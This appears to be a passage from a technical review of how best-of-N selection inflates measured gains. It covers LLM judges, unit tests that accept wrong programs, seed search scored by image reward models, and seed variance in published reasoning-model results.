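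Low recovery usually goes with high inflation. Landesberg reports that an answer whose label is 0.10 above its prompt's average gets a mark from the judge only about 0.018 above average, a slope of 0.18. The reverse slope measures how much the label rises with the mark. The product of the two slopes is the squared correlation. The correlation is 0.27, so the reverse slope is 0.27²/0.18, or about 0.4. If the relation is roughly linear, a best-of-N gain of 0.10 in the judge's marks corresponds to a gain of only about 0.04 in the labels.

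Rescaling the marks to fit a sample of labels, without changing their order, raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average across five judges but hardly changed recovery.

### Tied marks

The normal model predicts a recovery of 27%, but the judge's actual recovery was 21.0%. Landesberg attributes the shortfall partly to ties. The judge used only about 20 different scores on a scale from 0 to 100, and 66.5% of pairs of answers to the same prompt received the same score. When answers tie for the top score, the search has to pick among them at random.

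Ties reduce recovery most when they are for the top score. If quality is normally distributed, a judge that always identifies the worst of four answers and gives the other three the same score has a within-prompt correlation of 0.69 but a recovery of only 33%. A judge that always identifies the best answer and ties the other three has the same correlation and the same number of ties, but its recovery is 100%. The real judge was closer to the first kind, with at least two answers sharing the top score on 99% of a sample of 500 prompts.

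Averaging five separate marks for each answer cut that figure to 29%, but raised the accuracy of the choice only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Breaking ties improves accuracy only if the judge's marks tend to be higher for the better answer.

### Asking the judge to compare two answers

Landesberg also had the judge compare two answers directly instead of scoring each one separately. Across 7,000 pairs, the share of ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Where the separate scores had tied but the labels differed, the direct comparison agreed with the labels 78.5% of the time. About 500 of the pairs matched an ordinary answer with a deliberately bad one, so both recovery figures overstate recovery for choices between similar answers.

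The advantage of comparisons disappeared in stricter tests of best-of-4, where the judge compared all six pairs of answers to each prompt. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 26.2% with separate marks and 12.3% with comparisons, over 100 prompts. GPT-5 recovered 79.8% with separate marks and 68.6% with comparisons, over 40 prompts. The comparisons also used at least twice as many tokens. These samples are too small to show that comparisons are worse, but the results don't justify the extra tokens.

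GPT-5's 79.8% is hard to reconcile with the 21.0% in the main experiment. A likely explanation is that the main experiment reused a weaker judge's scores from an earlier paper. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes what appear to be the same prompts and answers, but it used GPT-5 for the reference labels and GPT-4.1-nano, a model about 16 times cheaper, as the judge. If the later study reused those scores, its main result is about GPT-4.1-nano. The experiment on 7,000 pairs would then have changed the judge as well as the form of the question, and much of the jump to 61.2% could be due to the better judge. The stricter tests are more reliable evidence because they used the same judge for both forms.

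### How far to trust the labels

Landesberg acknowledges that the labels in the main experiment are imperfect. They are probably one language model's opinion rather than human ratings. In the earlier paper, GPT-5 scored each answer once, with some randomness in its output, so part of the difference between two labels is noise. This noise biases measured recovery downwards because the "perfect" chooser picks the answer with the highest label and the same label then measures its gain, which inflates the best possible gain (the winner's curse). Under the normal model, if half of the within-prompt variance in the labels were independent noise, a measured recovery of 21% would mean a real recovery of about 30%. Biases that the judge and the labels share push measured recovery upwards.

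Five other judges marked answers to a shared set of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

For every judge, recovery stays within about six percentage points of the within-prompt correlation, while the overall correlation is always higher. GPT-5.2's lead is less informative if the labels came from GPT-5, a closely related model. A further test avoids that problem by using an answer key. On 512 maths problems with 32 answers each, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30 and recovery was 30%.

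In most of these tests the candidates came from several models or system prompts, whereas best-of-N usually draws all its answers from one. A pilot used four answers from Llama 3.3 70B to each of 24 prompts, with GPT-4.1-mini as judge and GPT-5.2 supplying the labels. The overall correlation was 0.70, the within-prompt correlation 0.29 and recovery 2.2%. The recovery figure is very uncertain with so few prompts, and its margin of error is about 30 percentage points either way if recovery varies between prompts as much as in the main experiment.

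A judge too weak to choose between individual answers may still be able to choose between whole systems by their average scores. Mishler, in *Even (very) noisy LLM evaluators are useful for improving AI agents*, compared 25 agents on each of five tasks, with 50 runs per agent. On the word game Wordle, the judge's scores correlated at 0.41 with success on single runs, but its average score for each agent correlated at 0.96 with the agent's success rate. On a business-management task, the correlations were only 0.22 and 0.50. Averaging does not remove bias, however. Landesberg and Narayan found that scores calibrated on ordinary answers overrated deliberately bad ones by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

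### Sampling until the tests pass

For programming tasks, a developer can replace the judge with unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and check its output. The search samples programs until one passes. Some wrong programs pass when the tests are incomplete.

Suppose that a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, that correct programs always pass, and that a wrong program passes with probability f. An attempt then produces a correct program that passes with probability p, and a wrong program that passes with probability (1 − p) × f. All other attempts fail the tests, and the search tries again. The chance that a returned program is correct is therefore

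p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

This doesn't depend on how many attempts the developer allows. More attempts only make it likelier that the search returns something. With p = 0.3 and f = 0.1:

| Attempts allowed | Returns a program that passes | Correct | Passes but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 30% | 7% |
| 4 | 84% | 68% | 16% |
| 16 | 99.9% | 81% | 19% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 81% | 19% |

Every returned program has a perfect selection score, but about 19% of them are wrong. Running the same tests again would not reveal this error because it comes from scorer bias. The tests show a gain of 63 percentage points from one attempt to unlimited attempts, but the true gain is 51. The gain is overstated by 12 points rather than 19 because the tests also overstate the single-attempt success rate by 7 points.

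Small searches with good tests lose very little accuracy. Iyengar proves that if correct answers always pass, accuracy is at most N × f below what a perfect checker would achieve. With f = 0.001 and ten attempts, the loss is at most one percentage point.

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that checkers for maths benchmarks often also reject some correct answers. If a correct answer passes with probability τ, then τ × p replaces p in both places where p stands alone in the formula. With τ = 0.5, the 81% in the example drops to 68%.

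When the checker is a language model, a developer may try to reduce f by taking a majority vote of several judges, but this helps only if the vote improves the ratio of correct to wrong answers that pass. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of eight judges. Voting there increased false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones, which lowered the ceiling on accuracy. This did not happen on GPQA, a set of science questions.

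### Easy and hard tasks

The formula applies to one task at a time, and using a benchmark's average values of p and f makes the ceiling look too high. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, give figures for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. They class 58% of the tasks as easy, with a success rate of 87% per attempt, and the other 42% as hard, with a success rate of 13%. The tests accept a quarter of the wrong programs. These values imply the following results:

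| Attempts allowed | Returns a program that passes | Correct | Passes but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.9% | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 81.6% | 64.4% | 17.2% |
| 10 | 99.4% | 71.4% | 28.0% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 71.6% | 28.4% |

Using the average success rate would give a ceiling of 84%, which is 12 points too high. The search usually finishes the easy tasks on the first attempt, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones. On a hard task, each attempt has a 13% chance of yielding a correct program and a 22% chance of yielding a wrong one that passes the tests. If a wrong program harms the developer as much as a correct one helps, the best policy is to stop after two attempts, even if computation is free.

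Stroebl and colleagues also measured the problem directly by taking programs that had passed the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP, another set of simple exercises, and running them on the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. One program, meant to return the positive numbers in a list, also rounded them down to integers. The original tests missed this error because they contained only integers. Among programs that had passed the original tests, those written by weaker models failed the larger tests more often than those written by stronger models. Some of the weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited sampling, because too many of their passing programs were wrong.

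Poor tests for some tasks caused most of this gap. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed the tests were correct. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the exercises are easy for current models, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

In 2026 Iyengar repeated the analysis on both benchmarks and on CodeContests, a set of competition problems, and found that a wrong program from a stronger model is more likely to pass. This is compatible with the earlier result, because stronger models also write fewer wrong programs. If a weak model has p = 0.2 and f = 0.05, 83% of its passing programs are correct. If a strong model has p = 0.8 and f = 0.2, 95% are correct, although its f is four times as high. A developer who measures f on one model's programs therefore can't assume that it holds for the next model.

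Fuller tests can also miss errors. Stroebl and colleagues counted any program that passed the extended test suites as correct, and they note that the true gap is larger if some of these programs were wrong. The experiment in *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) has a related limit. It filters programs with test sets of different strength from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, then uses the public and private tests combined to grade the programs that pass. This grading can catch errors that the weaker filters miss. The strongest filter uses the same combined tests, so every program that passes it is graded as correct, and the measured inflation is zero even if the tests miss errors.

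## Searching over random seeds in image generation

Image generation has no equivalent of a unit test, so searches for better images depend on learned scorers. Most of these searches use diffusion models. To train one, developers add noise to real images and teach a neural network to estimate the clean image. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise, an array of random numbers. At each step, the program that runs the process, called the sampler, uses the network's estimate to remove some of the noise. The user's prompt guides these steps, and after a few dozen of them a clean image remains.

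A seed is the number that initializes the random number generator and so determines the starting noise. If the sampler adds no further randomness, the same seed and prompt always give the same image. Unlike a training seed, this seed does not change the model. It can still change the content of the image, because the early sampling steps fix the coarse layout. For a prompt requesting two apples on a plate, one seed may produce two apples and another may produce three.

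Seed search is best-of-N sampling applied to images. The developer generates images from many random noise samples, scores how well each image fits the prompt or human taste, and keeps the one with the highest score.

### Random search and local search

Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, call this method random search. They compare it with a local method, zero-order search, which uses only the scores and not their gradients:

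1. Draw one random noise as the starting point.
2. Make several new noises at a fixed distance from it.
3. Generate an image from each and score the images.
4. Move to the noise with the best image and repeat from step 2.

Researchers usually count the cost in network evaluations, with one evaluation per denoising step. Horstmann, Clouser and Khezeli (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models for Infrared Data Generation*, give the formulas:

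random search = N × steps

local search = rounds × N × steps

Here N is the number of images, or the number per round in the local version. Ma and colleagues used 30 steps per image for the model FLUX.1-dev, so a budget of 2,880 evaluations is enough for 96 images. Using the same budget to run more steps on a single image would improve it little, because quality levels off after a few dozen steps.

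### Scoring the winners with other metrics

Ma and colleagues searched with three scorers on the 200 prompts of DrawBench, a general test set. The aesthetic predictor estimates how highly people would rate an image's looks and ignores the prompt. CLIPScore measures how well the image matches the text. ImageReward, trained on human ratings and rankings, covers both. An ensemble picks the image with the best average rank under all three. A language model that can read images, Gemini 1.5 Flash, graded the winners from 0 to 100 but took no part in the choice. The results for random search with 96 images per prompt were:

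| Chosen by | Aesthetic | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Ensemble | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Each of the three metrics rose most when seeds were chosen by that metric. Choosing by aesthetic score raised that score by 0.59, left ImageReward almost unchanged and lowered CLIPScore. Choosing by CLIPScore lowered the aesthetic score. Choosing by ImageReward raised CLIPScore a little and barely changed the aesthetic score.

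Ma and colleagues use the term "verifier hacking" for a search that fits the scorer's biases at the expense of the intended goal. Whether a preference counts as a bias depends on that goal. For example, the aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt by design, which is harmless if the developer wants only attractive pictures but a serious fault if the pictures must match a description.

The rule that recovery equals the within-prompt correlation also applies between two scorers. If A and B have a correlation of r across the images for one prompt, then

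gain in B when A chooses = r × gain in B when B chooses

The ratio of the two gains should therefore be the same if A and B swap roles. It is 3% in both directions for the aesthetic score and ImageReward, and −18% and −19% for the aesthetic score and CLIPScore. For ImageReward and CLIPScore, it is 27% and 41%, but CLIPScore has only two decimals here, so rounding could explain most of that gap. These scorers agree so little about which image is best that a gain in one is weak evidence of a gain in the others.

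The Gemini grade rose whichever scorer chose the image, so some of the improvement remained on this check. The check is imperfect, though, since *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025) found that ImageReward and similar specialised models matched people's overall judgments better than Gemini 1.5 Flash did. The gain also varied by criterion. When the ensemble chose from 64 images, the grade rose by 7.8 points for originality, 5.4 for emotional resonance and 4.5 for accuracy to the prompt, but only 0.6 for visual quality.

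Verifier hacking can also reduce variety. In a simpler experiment, Ma and colleagues generated images of the object classes in ImageNet, a large photo collection, and kept those that a classifier recognised most confidently. Individual images kept improving, but beyond a certain point the set as a whole resembled real photographs less because the selected images had become too alike. A scorer that rates one image at a time cannot detect this loss of variety.

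Local search is meant to limit hacking by staying close to its starting noise, and on ImageNet it did preserve more variety. On DrawBench, however, when images were selected by ImageReward score, local search achieved 87% of random search's gain in that score but only 69% of its gain in the Gemini grade. If local search had mainly avoided bias, it would have kept a larger share of the Gemini gain than of the ImageReward gain.

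Horstmann and colleagues compared local search with random search on infrared street scenes, giving each method a budget of 12 images. Local search achieved 63% of random search's gain in the selection score and 69% of its improvement in Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones.

### When one metric selects and evaluates

In *Flash-BoN*, Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) measured the gain from search when the same metric both selects the images and evaluates the result. With Wan2.1, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, search raised the ImageReward score by 270%, HPSv3 by 40% and VQAScore by 26%. ImageReward and HPSv3 are models of human preferences, while VQAScore uses a vision-language model to check whether the image matches the prompt.

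These percentages make ImageReward look far more biased than the others, but they are not comparable, because ImageReward's zero is arbitrary and its score without search was only 0.331. A better comparison keeps ImageReward as the measure and changes the scorer that chooses:

| Chosen by | ImageReward score | Gain over no search |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 1.22 | 0.89 |
| HPSv3 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
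| VQAScore | 0.59 | 0.26 |

About two thirds of the gain disappears when another scorer is used to choose the image. That loss doesn't directly measure ImageReward's inflation, because the other scorers also make mistakes and may miss images that really are better. Under the normal model, if two scorers measure the same quality, are equally reliable and have unrelated biases, their correlation equals their reliability. On those assumptions, roughly a third of ImageReward's gain would be real quality and two thirds would be bias.

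One of their examples shows such a bias. For the prompt "a plate without a banana but with two apples", ImageReward chose an image that contained a banana, yet scored it far higher than the images the other scorers chose.

Most of the inflation in seed search comes from bias in the scorer. Rescoring the images with the same metric cannot reveal this bias, because fixed reward models such as ImageReward repeat their errors. Using new seeds or prompts doesn't reveal it either.

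Error bars can miss inflation caused by a biased scorer. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) generated 50 images per prompt and repeated its best-of-N selection on 200 random subsets of them. The spread of the results shows how much they depend on which images the search draws. At N = 50 the spread is zero because every subset contains all 50 images, but the scorer's bias is unchanged.

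Rawal and colleagues recommend choosing with one model and evaluating with another. Choosing with general vision-language models raised all three metrics by 6 to 14%. These gains are more credible, though smaller, than those measured with the same metric used for choosing.

### Changing the scorer in a best-of-195 search

The choice of scorer also determines how much real improvement a search can find. Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, tested this with Infinity-2B. This model builds an image from discrete tokens in 13 rounds, from coarse to fine, and its randomness comes from sampling the tokens instead of from starting noise. For each prompt they kept one of 195 images, changing only the scorer. Separate vision models then checked the winners on T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark of prompts about the properties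 and arrangement of objects. The columns show which scorer chose the image:

| Prompt type | No search | Aesthetic | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Ensemble | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Shape | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Texture | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Spatial relations | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
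| Counting | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Complex | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

When the aesthetic predictor chose the image, generating 195 times as many images improved none of the six results and worsened three. For a prompt that asked for a metallic ring and a fluffy hat, the predictor chose an attractive image with no ring. On spatial relations, such as one object being to the left of another, selecting with ImageReward raised the score by 0.01. Selecting from the same number of images with LLaVA-OneVision, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model that others had tuned to judge prompt alignment, raised it by 0.10.

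ImageReward's small lead over LLaVA-OneVision on colour, shape and texture is less certain. The benchmark checks those three properties with a version of BLIP, a vision-language model. ImageReward is also built on BLIP, so the two may share biases. On spatial relations and counting, where the benchmark uses an unrelated object detector, LLaVA-OneVision did better.

A larger search mainly raised the score used to select the image. Riise and colleagues found that the best score among k images grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of k, up to 500 images, for ImageReward, CLIPScore and the aesthetic score. On DrawBench, selecting by ImageReward from 390 images instead of 54 raised ImageReward from 1.41 to 1.52, while CLIPScore stayed at 0.72 and the aesthetic score rose only from 6.06 to 6.11. A plot of ImageReward against compute would therefore show steady gains that barely appear in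 the other two metrics.

### Equal compute and human ratings

Counting network evaluations leaves out the time spent on scoring, which can be large. Infinity-2B takes about 800 milliseconds to generate an image. ImageReward takes 25 milliseconds to score it, and LLaVA-OneVision takes 500. LLaVA-OneVision is better at assessing spatial relations, but each candidate takes almost 60% longer to generate and score than with ImageReward.

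Leaving out scoring time can reverse comparisons between methods. Guided searches score unfinished images, drop the weak ones and branch from the strong ones. Rawal and colleagues found that one such method, breadth-first search, slightly beat best-of-N at large budgets when both used the same number of network evaluations. When both had the same running time, best-of-N did better because breadth-first search spent so much time on scoring.

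Flash-BoN makes quick drafts by skipping some of the network's computation, picks the best draft and finishes only that one at full quality. Its developers tested it on the benchmark GenAI-Bench, with one model choosing and another evaluating. Averaged over time budgets of up to 300 seconds, it scored 0.68 with FLUX.1-dev, against 0.60 for best-of-N. With the small Wan2.1 model, the scores were 0.66 and 0.65. *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (2026) also compared methods at equal running time. Its scorer, which needs less computation, improved results by 3.1% in best-of-2 but by only 0.5% in best-of-6.

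*Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (Guimarães and Perona, 2026) adds human ratings. Its method, PSP, starts eight images and uses ImageReward to score the network's early estimate of each final picture. It keeps four images after a quarter of the steps and two after half, then finishes those two and returns the better one. This takes as much computation as generating 8 × ¼ + 4 × ¼ + 2 × ½ = 4 full images, the same as best-of-4.

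The study tested three versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion on the 553 prompts of GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check for the requested objects, counts, colours and positions. Three people judged whether each image matched its prompt, and the majority decided.

| Model | Method | ImageReward | GenEval | People say it matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | One image | −0.159 | 43.4% | 43.1% |
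| | Best-of-4 | 0.655 | 54.2% | 59.4% |
| | PSP | 0.827 | 57.4% | 62.4% |
| SDXL | One image | 0.431 | 52.9% | 53.1% |
| | Best-of-4 | 1.098 | 62.9% | 68.2% |
| | PSP | 1.224 | 64.5% | 71.3% |
| SD 3.5 | One image | 1.045 | 71.3% | 78.7% |
| | Best-of-4 | 1.336 | 74.7% | 83.1% |
| | PSP | 1.380 | 74.7% | 84.1% |

Searching still helps when humans judge the images. Best-of-4 raised the share of matching images by 16.3 percentage points for SD 1.5, 15.1 for SDXL and 4.4 for SD 3.5, and each gain was larger than the one measured by GenEval's detector. ImageReward is biased, but using it to select from only four images still produces much better matches.

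PSP's advantage over best-of-4 is much smaller, at 3.0, 3.1 and 1.0 points. The study gives only totals, but assuming people's verdicts on the two methods differed for 20% of prompts, the standard error of each difference would be about 1.9 points. No single model's result would then be conclusive, though PSP did better with all three. PSP also took 5 to 13% longer than best-of-4, because it decodes and scores unfinished images.

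Ranking methods by ImageReward alone would have been misleading about DSearch, a tree search that Guimarães and Perona ran at the same nominal compute. On SD 1.5, DSearch scored higher than best-of-4 on ImageReward (0.783 to 0.655), but people accepted 51.4% of its images, compared with 59.4% for best-of-4. On SDXL, DSearch again had the higher ImageReward score and the lower human rating. Bias in ImageReward may not be the only cause of the disagreement, since DSearch used a sampler that adds noise at every step and best-of-4 did not.

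The human ratings cover only how well each image matches the prompt. Guimarães and Perona also asked whether each image was of good quality, but only to keep that judgment from influencing the answer about the match, and they did not report the replies. A search could therefore have picked less attractive images without lowering the human scores in the table.

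## Choosing among training runs and private model variants

The result of training a language model also depends on a random seed. The seed sets the order of the training examples, the starting values of any new weights and, in reinforcement learning, which answers the model tries. Two runs of the same recipe with different seeds therefore produce different models with different scores. A researcher who trains three times and publishes the best run has searched over three candidates, even if the paper reports a single experiment. Trying several learning rates or keeping the best of several saved checkpoints adds candidates.

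Suppose a new training method is exactly as good as the old one, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. A researcher runs the old method once and the new one three times, then compares the best new run with the old one. On average, the new method will look better by κ₃ × 5, or about 4.2 points. It will score higher three times in four, because the old method's only run has a one-in-four chance of being the best of the four. With five new runs, the average lead is 5.8 points and the new method scores higher five times in six.

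### Evaluation seeds and training seeds

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a finished model gets a different score each time someone tests it. An evaluation seed fixes those random choices. Changing the seed doesn't change the model, so differences in score between evaluation seeds are measurement noise.

Differences between training seeds are noise when the claim is about the training method, but not when it is about a particular model. A run that went well by luck still produced a better model, and its users will benefit, although that luck does not carry over to the next run of the same method.

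If five runs of one method have a standard deviation of 3 points between training seeds and 4 points between evaluation seeds, their scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. The best run scores about 5.8 points above the average.

| Claim about the best run | Real | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| This model is better than the method's average model | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| This method usually produces a model this good | 0 | 5.8 |

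Testing the winning model again would cut its lead to about 2.1 points, and adding more questions would not cut it further. Only new training runs can show that the remaining lead was luck. A company releasing a model needs that particular model to be better, while a paper proposing a method usually claims that the method produces better models.

### Published gains tested again

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much evaluation seeds affect scores on mathematics tests. They ran nine models with 20 seeds each and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. The variation was largest on AIME'24 and AMC'23, two sets of competition problems with only 30 and 40 questions. One more correct answer on AIME'24 raises the score by 3.3 points.

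The top of that range is too high for a standard deviation from sampling alone. If a model answers 30 questions independently, the standard deviation of its score can't exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. In the same paper's later tests with ten seeds, every standard deviation on AIME'24 was below 9. The 15 points may be the gap between a model's best and worst seeds. Even with a standard deviation of 5, the best of 20 seeds would beat the model's average by more than 9 points.

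This much noise also changes rankings. Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, gave 20 reasoning models 80 attempts at each question in four 30-question tests. On the hardest test, ranking the models by a single attempt per question reversed roughly one pair in ten compared with the ranking from all 80 attempts. Both rankings used the same 30 questions, so the true error is larger if those questions happened to suit some models.

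Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models with the same software, using ten seeds for the small tests and settings suited to each model. The developers of the models below all started from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and trained it further with reinforcement learning. The figures are average percentages of correct answers.

| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | AMC'23 |
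|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 | 22.3 | 71.5 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 75.0 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 | 22.7 | 73.0 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 | 69.2 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 72.5 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 | 24.0 | 79.5 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 78.8 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 76.2 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement when they retested the models. They also found none for STILL-3 or for Light-R1, a larger model that scored 53.0 on AIME'24, compared with 52.3 for the model it was trained from. They considered DeepScaleR the only one with robust gains across benchmarks.

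Some of these verdicts are less certain than they sound. The difference between two averages on AIME'24 has a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so STILL-3's 6-point lead is probably not just luck in sampling answers. The stronger evidence against STILL-3 is that its lead fell to 1.7 points on the newer AIME'25 questions. FastCuRL did about as well as DeepScaleR except on AIME'25, where it trailed by less than two standard errors.

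Other gains held up well. OpenThinker, which was trained on worked solutions written by a stronger model, scored 30.5 on AIME'24 and 26.0 on AIME'25, compared with 12.3 and 7.3 for the model it started from. Reinforcement learning also produced clear gains when it started from base models that had not been trained to follow instructions.

Some gains disappeared in the retest, but that doesn't show that anyone had picked a lucky seed. The original evaluations used different software and settings, and the choice of computing cluster alone changed one model's AIME'24 score by up to 8%. Hochlehnert and colleagues list 32 answers per question for the original Open-RS tests. Averaging that many would leave a sampling error of only about one point, so luck in evaluation explains little of the lost gains. Choosing among checkpoints or testing the starting model under worse settings could explain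 more. The retest covered only the released checkpoints, so it can't show how much another training run would have differed.

### How much training runs differ

Recent measurements of training-seed variance differ greatly. At the low end, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to write code, with three seeds per setting. The standard deviation was about 0.5 points or less for models with 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1.0 for models with 7 billion. *MLToolBench* (2026) found about 1 point for a 35-billion-parameter agent that does machine-learning work. The paper evaluated the final checkpoint of every run and chose none by test score. Its training method beat the standard one by 20.8 points on familiar tasks and 5.0 on unfamiliar ones, and its worst seed beat the standard method's best seed on both.

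Other projects found much more variation. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), coding agents tried to improve a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Most standard deviations over three training seeds were between 1 and 3 points, but one reached 5.6 on mathematics and another 6.9 on code. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. Accuracy differed by 7.7 points between the best and worst of three seeds, more of a difference than any tested change to the data or recipe made. All three models still reasoned entirely in Greek and at similar length.

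Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. If scores are normally distributed, a measured standard deviation of 1 point is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 6 points. The low figures are encouraging, but they do not show that a different project can rely on a single run.

How much results vary between seeds also depends on the task. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. By their formula, the standard deviation was 0.07 points on one task and 18.2 on another. No seed, including 42, which many programmers use by habit, did best across the tasks.

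### How many runs a comparison needs

If σ is the standard deviation between runs and a researcher trains n models with each of two methods, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ × √(2/n). In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For a real gain Δ to pass that threshold 80% of the time, it must be 0.84 standard errors larger still. Setting Δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

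n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ² / Δ²

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) applies this formula with a run-to-run standard deviation of about 5 points. Detecting a 5-point gain then takes 16 runs of each method, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes 99. The table repeats the calculation for other values within the range measured above.

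| Standard deviation between runs | 5-point gain | 3-point gain | 2-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 points | 6 | 16 | 36 |
| 5 points | 16 | 44 | 99 |
| 7 points | 31 | 86 | 193 |

The smallest counts are one or two runs too low, because the formula treats the standard deviation as known. Halving the gain or doubling the standard deviation quadruples the number of runs needed. With three runs per method, a lab can confirm a 2-point gain only if its training is unusually stable.

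Verma warns that σ must come from independent training runs, not from repeated tests of one model or fluctuations in a score during training. One of the book's own examples seems to break this rule. Verma compared a 32-billion-parameter model trained in a 4-bit number format with one trained in a 16-bit format. On AIME'24, the 16-bit model had led by 6.7 points with a single seed, but the 4-bit model led by a non-significant 2.5 points when averaged over four seeds, and Verma withdrew the earlier claim. The standard deviations were 2.9 points for the 4-bit model and 8.5 for the 16-bit one.

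The book concludes that the 4-bit format reduces the number of runs needed from 56 to about 7, roughly the ratio these two standard deviations imply. But Verma describes the test as a "4-seed evaluation", so the seeds apparently changed only the sampled answers and would not measure how much training runs vary. Even as a comparison of evaluation noise, the result is weak, because with four scores each, two equally noisy models would differ this much about one time in ten.

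### An untrained model that appeared to learn

Some researchers now count the individual problems that a model starts or stops solving after training, since an average score can hide both changes. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested these counts on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They trained copies in several ways and ran the same evaluation on an untrained copy. Any change measured in the untrained copy had to be an error.

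In the first test, the untrained model answered 200 mathematics problems twice, with random word choice switched off. It seemed to gain 6 problems and lose 9. Servers process many requests together, which can slightly alter the arithmetic and change the answer. In a separate check, sending requests one at a time reduced changed verdicts from 16 to 4. The researchers therefore switched to 128 sampled answers per problem and counted a change only when the share of correct answers crossed the band between 41% and 59%. By this measure, the untrained model lost one problem and gained none.

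A second statistic was meant to show whether training adds new abilities. It counts a problem as "expanded" if the original model never solved it in 128 attempts and the trained model solved it at least once. On 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME competitions, the untrained model never solved 25. When the researchers ran the same untrained model again, it solved 7 of those 25 once each, so the statistic would count them as "expanded" even though no training had taken place.

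The cause is the winner's curse in reverse. The statistic selects problems that received the lowest possible score in the first evaluation, so those scores are too low on average. Suppose a model solves a problem on 0.5% of attempts. It has a 53% chance of failing 128 attempts in a row, and a 47% chance of solving the problem at least once in the next 128. Such a problem can easily look impossible before training and possible afterwards, even if the model has not changed.

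Requiring two correct answers removed all seven false expansions, but further measurement showed that false expansions could still occur. The researchers measured the null, the value that a statistic takes when nothing has changed, by comparing evaluations of the untrained model. They had run one at the start of every training experiment, which gave them eleven independent evaluations and 110 ordered pairs. The average false expansion rate was 17.6% with a threshold of one correct answer and 5.8% with a threshold of two. The latter is about the same as the 4.8% measured for one form of self-training. Four evaluations would not have been enough, since estimates from different sets of four ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%.

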